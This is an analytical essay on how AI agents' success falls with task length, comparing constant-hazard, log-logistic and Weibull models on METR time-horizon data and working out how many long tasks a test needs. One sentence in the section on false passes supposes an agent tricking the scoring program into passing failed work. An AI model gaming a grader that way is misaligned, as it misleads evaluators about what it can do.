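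If each subtask's chance of success is drawn independently, the average success rate on a task with n subtasks is the average chance raised to the power n, because the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. Success therefore still decays exponentially with n, however widely the subtasks vary in difficulty. A power law requires some link between the subtasks, so that an agent that passes the early ones is more likely to pass the later ones.

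Hilton's model contains such a link. Suppose the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's best is m. Each subtask is easy enough with probability m, so the agent passes all n_T subtasks with probability m^(n_T). For a given m, this is a constant hazard of −ln m per subtask. Across repeated draws, −ln m follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/n_M, so the average success probability is the same integral as in the mixture of tasks. Hilton's model differs from the mixture in that the agent can be lucky in its own draw on a given attempt, as well as in the task it receives.

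Hilton noted that the constant-hazard model leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, while the hardest-subtask model leaves out failures on easier subtasks. In a better model, longer tasks would contain both more subtasks and harder ones, but this would require extra parameters, and Hilton thought the data were too noisy to estimate them. Ord agreed that the constant-hazard model was only a first approximation and expected a better model eventually.

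Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, also writes success as a product, but lets the steps depend on one another by making each factor the chance of doing a step well enough given that the earlier steps went well. In METR's original fit, errors are correlated within groups of AI models. Ududec's version removes this correlation but leaves a similar one among tasks, which Ududec couldn't explain. Some groups of tasks seem to be easy or hard together for reasons that neither the time humans take nor Ududec's model captures.

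### What the average curve can't settle

Zhao shows that any log-logistic curve with β at most 1 is a mixture of constant hazards, so even a perfectly measured curve would give no evidence that an agent's hazard falls as it works. It therefore doesn't follow from Weibull fits with κ below 1 that hazard falls during a task, though Ord has since read them as a sign that it does. The exponential mixture above is the case β = 1. At lower β, the mixture has more tasks with hazards near zero and more with very high hazards.

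Zhao's second result covers hazards that change during a task. It assumes that a task's accumulated hazard grows as t^k, with a multiplier that differs between tasks. Within a single task, k has the same role as κ in the Weibull curve, so the hazard rises if k is above 1. Zhao proves that a mixture of such tasks can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k is at least β. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising if β is 0.6, but it must be rising if β is above 1.

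So the average can follow a power law even if agents get steadily worse during each task. Ord found the same in an earlier paper for hazards that rise as any power of time, provided that their scale varies evenly from zero upward. The power law disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as human mortality does in later life.

### What repeated runs add

METR's repeated runs on the same task can show whether tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent, which the average curve can't. For tasks exactly at the horizon, with β = 1, the average success rate is 50%. Two runs on the same task then both succeed 25% of the time if the tasks are all equally hard, but 50% of the time if the agent can always do half of them and never the other half.

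If each task has a constant hazard λ but λ differs between tasks, the chance that two runs at the same task both succeed is an intermediate figure. For a t-hour task it is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt), the same as the chance of succeeding once at a task of length 2t with the same hazard. Averaged across tasks, this is S(2t), or 33% at the horizon. In Zhao's more general model it is S(2^(1/k) · t), so an evaluator can estimate k by comparing how often one run succeeds with how often two runs both succeed.

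This method usually gives a k well above 1 on METR's data. For Opus 4.6, 1/k is 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.93, so k is about 1.9. On TH1.1, the interval for k lies entirely above 1 for nine of the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. But when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten intervals lay entirely above 1. Runs that fail together for some shared technical reason would also make k look too high.

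Even a reliable estimate of k would show how the hazard changes within a task only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR records only whether the agent finished, so its data usually can't show that the assumption is false.

Zhao therefore tested it on an arithmetic task in which a program can check every step. The model starts with a number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. The 24-step version is identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

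Accuracy on the shared steps fell in all four of Zhao's experiments, including one with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. The experiments used a synthetic exercise and small models, so they don't prove that METR's long tasks have harder beginnings. But a month-long software project usually comes with more code and more requirements on the first day than an hour-long one. Until someone checks agents' progress partway through comparable tasks, a high k is better read as a description of differences between tasks. For a task of given difficulty, success drops from likely to unlikely over a narrower range of lengths than a constant hazard implies.

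### How much real tasks differ

The repeated runs leave little doubt that tasks of the same length differ greatly. METR reports that GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. With six attempts per task, the constant-hazard mixture with β = 1 predicts more mixed results than that. Success rates at the horizon would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes every score from zero to six equally likely. The agent would succeed on all six attempts for one task in seven and fail all six for another one in seven. If every task had a 50% success rate, each of those two outcomes would occur on only one task in 64.

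Real tasks near GPT-5's horizon are therefore more all-or-nothing than the simple mixture predicts. Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 on TH1.0 (1/k = 0.27 and β = 1.11) fit much better, with six attempts all succeeding on 37% of tasks and all failing on 40%. Hilton's model also predicts too few all-or-nothing tasks if the agent draws new numbers for each attempt, because it too spreads success rates evenly at the horizon. It would fit better if the agent kept most of its numbers from one attempt to the next, as it might if the numbers represented skills it has or lacks.

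Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of run sets were unanimous, which indicates that the pattern extends beyond GPT-5. The 60% expected from independent runs is already high because most tasks are far above or below a given agent's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's more detailed model gives each task a difficulty shared by all the AI systems, but they still had to add a correlation between one system's runs on the same task. Difficulty on a single scale therefore doesn't fully explain which tasks a system can do. One agent may be able to do a task that another agent with the same horizon fails every time.

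Moss's analysis estimates how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It models each task's difficulty as a part that depends on its length plus a random part. An increase of one standard deviation in the random part has the same effect as multiplying the task's length by 4.7, so a two-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for an agent as an average nine-hour task. Part of this spread must come from errors in the human times, which Moss treats as exact.

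Moss then separates success on a typical task (one of average difficulty for its length) from average success over all tasks of that length. The two are equal at the 50% horizon. On shorter tasks, the unusually hard ones pull the average below the typical rate, which explains the tenfold gap between the two 80% horizons. On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the unusually easy ones pull the average above the typical rate. Someone who judges an agent by ordinary long tasks will therefore underestimate its average success rate on them.

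### What 17% means for one task

The published fit for Opus 4.6 predicts 17% success on month-long tasks, which is probably too high. The table still uses 17% as the average for all five possibilities, to show how differently the same average can apply to one particular job. The hardest-subtask row assumes that the task's numbers stay fixed and the agent draws new ones each time. The next row uses the mixture of constant hazards that gives β = 0.6, and the row after that uses Zhao's estimate of k for Opus 4.6.

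| Reading of the 17% | Success on the median task | Tasks solved more often than not | At least one success in six attempts | Second success after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally hard | 17% | none | 67% | 17% |
| Hardest subtask | 13% | 3% | 55% | 29% |
| Constant hazards that differ | 0.02% | 16% | 29% | 70% |
| Zhao's k for Opus 4.6 | near zero | 17% | 23% | 83% |
| Always or never | zero | 17% | 17% | 100% |

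If all month-long tasks were equally hard, a manager could run the agent six times and would probably get one good result, but would have to check all six. Under the lower three rows, most of the extra attempts would be wasted. The evidence from repeated runs supports those rows, but it comes from tasks that take hours, and nobody has run the same comparison on month-long ones.

The first attempt is then the most informative. With constant hazards that differ, one failure lowers the chance of success on the next attempt from 17% to 6%, and one success raises it to 70%. With Zhao's k, the figures are 4% and 83%. After a failure, splitting up the task, specifying it better or trying a different agent would usually make more sense than running the same agent on the same task again.

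The differences between tasks also affect which work an agent could do without close checking. METR notes that some tasks, where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. If every month-long task had a 17% success rate, none would qualify. If each task instead had a constant hazard that differed from task to task, about 2% would qualify, but a manager would need some way other than their length to recognize them in advance.

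## Testing the competing predictions against task data

Almost all published comparisons of success curves use METR's tasks of up to 30 hours. These comparisons give good grounds for rejecting a constant hazard as a description of average success. They don't establish whether the log-logistic or the Weibull curve fits better, although the two curves' predicted success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on month-long work differ by more than a factor of two.

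### Ord's case for a constant hazard

In 2025, Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts of success by task length for six agents, which already showed METR's log-logistic curves. He judged that the exponential fitted better for some agents, worse for others and about as well overall. Given such similar fits, he preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one free parameter instead of two.

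A constant hazard also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the estimates were. A constant hazard could also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at the same rate, since halving the hazard doubles both. But this is weak evidence for the model, because a log-logistic curve with a stable slope predicts equal growth too.

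The results for people did not fit a constant hazard. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so under a constant hazard their success rate would fall to 25% at three hours and about 0.4% at 12 hours. Their actual rate at 12 hours was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting their own mistakes. But the testers also differed in ability, and averaging over stronger and weaker people would slow the decline too.

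Ord presented the constant hazard as a starting assumption and asked for a formal comparison with METR's curve.

### Hamilton's Weibull fits

Gus Hamilton made that comparison in January 2026 by fitting Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's data. A constant hazard corresponds to κ = 1, so the fitted κ tests Ord's hypothesis. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model and for the human testers.

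In February, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. Most models had a κ of around 0.6, which had changed little as models improved, while the human value was about 0.37. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, a κ of 0.37 gives 20% success and a κ of 0.6 gives 6%.

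The models all attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If some task lengths are wrong, they distort every model's curve in a similar way. Errors in task length also make fitted curves shallower, which would push κ below 1 even if the true hazard were constant. These errors probably can't explain the whole effect, because with the spread of lengths and errors used earlier to estimate the flattening of β, a true κ of 1 would be estimated as about 0.8.

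Hamilton compared how well the Weibull and log-logistic curves fitted data from 14 AI models. Each curve has two parameters, so neither had an advantage in flexibility. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for the other seven. An analysis that pooled the models slightly favored the log-logistic.

Ord still slightly preferred the Weibull curve, thinking it more plausible before seeing any data, but warned that nobody knew which was right. The Weibull fit's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one, but only part of that gap comes from the shape of the tails. If the two curves had the same 50% and 80% horizons, their 99% horizons would differ by a factor of only 1.8 when β is 1 and 2.6 when β is 0.6. The fitted curves must already differ at 80% to produce a twentyfold gap.

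The estimates for individual models are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low κ produces this pattern, so Ord expected the model's κ to be close to the human one, but the fitted value was similar to those of other AI models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected there was too little data on any one model.

### METR's cross-validation

METR tested how well different curves predicted results left out of the fit, because a curve can fit well by matching noise in the data. For each agent and each family of similar tasks, METR fitted the curve without that agent's attempts on the family and then predicted them. It left out whole families because the result on one task can reveal the results on its near-copies. It scored the predictions by squared error and by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

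The log-logistic curve with one slope for all agents ranked first on both scores. The ordinary log-logistic fit, the version with a reliability ceiling, the Weibull curve and LOESS all scored nearly as well.

LOESS predicts each task from a local trend fitted to the half of the tasks closest to it in length. It has no formula for the tail and gives no prediction for a month-long task, yet it did about as well in this test as METR's own curve. A high score therefore shows that a curve interpolates well. Most of the tasks left out have others of similar length on either side, so a curve can predict them even if it is wrong about longer tasks.

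Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison of slopes using cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four and scored the results on 12 measures. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of them. Six of the measures directly assessed the 50% and 80% horizons, but none specifically tested success rates of 5 to 20%, the range that matters for tasks many horizons long. When Nguyen and Fithian examined other success rates, their spline models had a clear advantage over the straight line only above about 40%.

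A stricter test would fit each curve to tasks shorter than two hours and use it to predict results on tasks longer than eight. For an agent with a half-hour horizon, an eight-hour task is 16 horizons long. If β is 1, the log-logistic curve predicts about 6% success there, and the Weibull curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons predicts about 0.1%. However, TH1.1 has few tasks that long. If an agent attempted 20 of them, the log-logistic curve would predict about one success and the Weibull curve none, so a single task with an overestimated length could reverse the result.

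### Why a good fit leaves the tail open

The table compares predictions for Opus 4.6 from METR's log-logistic and Weibull fits with those from a constant hazard and a 12-hour horizon.

| Task length | Log-logistic | Weibull | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 74% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 56% | 63% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 32% | 18% |
| Month | 17% | 7% | 0.0065% |

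The constant-hazard curve is badly wrong well inside the measured range. It predicts one or two failures per 100 attempts at a 15-minute task, while the other two curves predict nine or ten. METR has enough short tasks to detect a difference of that size, so most of the evidence against a constant hazard comes from short tasks, even though the practical disagreement is about long ones.

The log-logistic and Weibull curves are within about a percentage point of each other up to eight hours and four or five points apart at 30 hours, where the suite ends, so almost any results that support one also support the other. METR considers that TH1.1 barely constrains the long end of the curve.

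A two-parameter curve can't fit the long tasks independently of the shorter ones. In its January note on limitations, METR points out that the fit has too few parameters to estimate the 20% and 80% horizons separately. If an agent improves on tasks near its 20% horizon, its fitted 80% horizon can fall. METR would prefer a more flexible curve but thought the suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

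### What the November 2026 update adds

TH2 has the kind of tasks that TH1.1 lacks, and Faisal reports that frontier models can now complete tasks of about a working week.

The new 50% horizon of 40 hours is not evidence for either family of curves, because every curve gives 50% success at its 50% horizon. Success rates in the tail therefore remain as uncertain as before.

The growth rate does help show whether difficulty for AI keeps rising at the same rate with the log of task length beyond 30 hours. If difficulty had begun to rise twice as fast, the same improvement in ability would have produced half as many doublings of the horizon. The reported doubling time, about 3.6 months, didn't lengthen when longer tasks were added to the suite. This is only mild evidence against a sharp change, because agents may also have improved faster over the same period.

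Success rates on the longest TH2 tasks would be much more informative than the horizon, especially for older agents. GPT-5 had a horizon of about four hours on TH1.1, so a week-long task is about ten times its horizon. Zhao's fit for GPT-5 gives 14% success at a week, the Weibull curve through the same two horizons gives 5%, and a constant hazard gives 0.1%. An evaluator could make these predictions from TH1.1 data before running GPT-5 on TH2's week-long tasks.

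The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. The relevant diagnostic for the shape of the tail is a plot of each agent's observed success by task length, extended well beyond its horizon and compared with more than one fitted curve. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting estimated difficulty against human time whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks. This plot would reveal a new flat or steep stretch that checks on a straight-line model would miss.

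### How many long tasks a test needs

A single success by Opus 4.6 on a fairly sampled month-long task would be strong evidence against a constant hazard. The probability of that success is 17% under the log-logistic curve and 0.0065% under a constant hazard, a ratio of about 2,600.

The strength of that evidence depends on knowing the horizon. If the horizon is 66 hours, the top of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, a constant hazard also gives 17% success on month-long tasks. That figure is below 1% if the horizon is under 25 hours. An evaluator therefore needs results on tasks near the horizon as well as on month-long tasks.

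A single failure is weaker evidence than a single success. If the true success rate is 17%, as the log-logistic curve predicts, the chance of 16 failures in a row is 0.83^16, or about 5%, so a run that long would count against that curve. It would not support a constant hazard over the Weibull curve, because 16 straight failures would happen 31% of the time at the Weibull's predicted success rate of 7%. It would take about 41 straight failures to count as strongly against the Weibull prediction.

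To separate two success rates that are both well above zero, an evaluator needs enough tasks to estimate the rate itself. Let p0 be the lower rate and p1 the higher one. To have an 80% chance of detecting p1 when it is true, and at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting p0, the number of independent tasks is approximately

n = [(1.645 · √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 · √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]².

For predicted success rates of 7% and 17%, this gives about 55 tasks. An exact calculation gives a similar number, 58. If an evaluator runs 58 tasks and rejects the 7% prediction after eight or more successes, they would reject it 5% of the time if the true rate is 7% and 79% of the time if it is 17%.

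The next table applies the formula to several possible tests. Its last column counts one successful human attempt per task. The predictions for the 40-hour model assume β = 0.6.

| Agent and task length | Length in horizons | Log-logistic | Weibull | Tasks needed | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 30 hours | 2.5 | 37% | 32% | 740 | 22,000 |
| Opus 4.6, month | 14 | 17% | 7% | 55 | 9,200 |
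| 40-hour model, month | 4.2 | 30% | 25% | 470 | 78,000 |
| 40-hour model, quarter | 12.5 | 18% | 9% | 80 | 40,000 |
| GPT-5, week | 10 | 14% | 5% | 47 | 1,900 |

A task's length relative to the agent's time horizon matters more than its length in hours. Testing a weaker agent therefore takes the least human work, because a week-long task is already far into that agent's tail. For GPT-5, the human timings would take about 1,900 hours, less than the 2,529 hours METR recorded for the whole of TH1.0. Testing the 40-hour model on month-long tasks would take about 30 times the TH1.0 total. GPT-5's tail might differ from a newer agent's, but Hamilton's finding that κ changed little from model to model makes this less of a concern.

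Even a clear result at one task length would not show which family of curves is correct. METR's shared-slope fit, a power law, predicts 8% success for Opus 4.6 on month-long tasks, so a result of 7% or 8% would fit both families. The predictions diverge on longer tasks. On a quarter-long task, the shared-slope curve gives 3% and the Weibull curve 1%. On a year-long task, they give 1% and about 0.01%, and rejecting 1% would take around 300 failures in a row. Confirming a power law requires testing a range of lengths to check that each doubling reduces success by the same proportion.

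### Wrong lengths and false passes

These sample sizes assume that a month-long task really takes a month. But about 20% of experts' estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. If the errors are equally likely in both directions, about one in ten tasks estimated at a month actually takes about a week or less. Averaging over errors of this size raises the constant-hazard prediction for Opus 4.6 from 0.0065% to about 3%. A single success would then be about six times as probable under the log-logistic curve as under constant hazard, rather than 2,600 times.

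Before evaluators draw conclusions from an agent's success on a long task, a good precaution is to pay people to complete the same task and time them. Evaluators don't need to time people on every failed task, but their checks should follow a rule fixed in advance. If they shorten the time labels of passed tasks and never check failed ones, long tasks will look harder than they are.

Grading errors have a similar effect. If the scoring program wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, perhaps because the agent found a way to trick it, the expected pass rate under a constant hazard is 1%. One pass is then only about 18 times as probable under the log-logistic curve as under a constant hazard. METR describes the opposite problem for short tasks. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no agent can score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon is zero. METR thinks measuring 99% horizons properly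 would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

An evaluation can also record a failure when an agent has only run out of time or tokens, the units of text a model processes. METR limits both in its runs and checks whether each agent had a large enough token budget, but a month-long task is more likely than an hour-long one to exhaust any given budget. If agents run out before making a fatal error, their measured success rate on long tasks will be too low, and the tail will look too thin.

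### Which tasks enter the sample

Successes that companies choose to publicize are a biased sample of tasks. Suppose a company tries 100 month-long projects and announces the best one. Under a constant hazard and a 12-hour horizon, the chance of at least one success is only 0.6%, so an announced success would be evidence against that model. But it could not distinguish a 7% success rate from a 17% one, because at least one success in 100 attempts is almost certain at either rate. To distinguish them, an evaluator needs to know how many projects failed.

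Benchmarks have selection effects of their own. METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two. If designers drop long tasks that turn out to be easy for AI, they remove the successes that would produce a power-law tail. The need for automatic grading biases results upward instead. Developers train models extensively on automatically graded problems, so scores on such tasks tend to overstate performance on ordinary work.

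Naam estimates that, for the same models, 80% horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. If price is a reasonable stand-in for hours, length hardly predicts success on those jobs, so a fit to them would have a slope near zero and extending it to a month would be meaningless. A test of the tail therefore applies only to the kind of task it sampled.

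### Splitting a long task into parts

Month-long tasks are hard to build, so evaluators may divide one into shorter parts and test those. If anyone checks or repairs the work between parts, the test no longer measures whether an AI can complete the whole task on its own.

Completing a month of supervised work is not evidence against a constant hazard, because checks and retries can raise the success rate substantially. An agent with a constant hazard and a 12-hour horizon has a 63% chance of completing an eight-hour part of a task, and a month contains about 21 such parts. Without help, the agent completes all of them 0.0065% of the time. If someone checks each part and gives the agent a second try after a failure, the success rate rises to about 5%. With up to three tries at each part, it is 34%.

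Treating the parts as separate tasks causes a different error. Twenty-one results on eight-hour parts measure performance on eight-hour tasks. If each part starts from a correct version of the previous one, the results also exclude mistakes that an agent would have carried forward. An evaluator can avoid both errors by recording progress at fixed points without giving the agent feedback. The final result still counts as one month-long attempt, and the record shows where the failures happened.

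### Repeated runs

Repeated runs on one task add less information than runs on new tasks, because their results are correlated. If each task gets m runs and the correlation between runs is ρ, those runs are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. One of METR's alternative fits assumed a correlation of 0.1, which would make six runs worth four tasks. The mixture of constant hazards that gives 17% success at a month implies a correlation of 0.64, and Zhao's estimate of k for Opus 4.6 implies about 0.8. At those values, six runs are worth only 1.4 or 1.2 tasks.

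Running ten month-long tasks six times each would produce 60 results but only about as much information as running 12 to 14 tasks once each. Distinguishing a 7% success rate from a 17% one would take 39 to 46 tasks with six runs each, compared with 55 tasks run once. A few repeats can still be worthwhile because human timing is the main cost of a new task and agent runs are comparatively cheap.

Testing more agents on the same tasks also adds limited information. An unusually easy month-long task will raise the success rate of every agent that tries it, so testing five agents on 55 tasks provides much less information than testing one agent on 275. Results may also be correlated across tasks built from the same codebase or by the same designer, so a plan that calls for 55 independent tasks should count families of related tasks rather than individual tasks.

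### What a long-task prediction should state

A prediction is much easier to judge if it comes with the following information, shown here for Opus 4.6 and month-long tasks.

- **The range of the data.** METR fitted the curve to software tasks of up to 30 hours, many of the longest with estimated lengths. A month is 5.6 times as long as the longest task and 14 times the 50% horizon.
- **The horizon and slope, with a joint interval.** The fitted values are 12 hours and 0.6. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra quotes covers the horizon alone, so it needs replacing with a joint interval for both values.
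- **At least two families of curves.** METR's log-logistic fit gives 17% and its Weibull fit 7%. A log-logistic fit with a shared slope gives 8%, so it helps to vary the slope as well as the family.
- **Whether the number is an average or applies to a particular task.** These are averages over self-contained tasks with clear scoring. For a specific month-long project, the success rate is probably either close to zero or fairly high.
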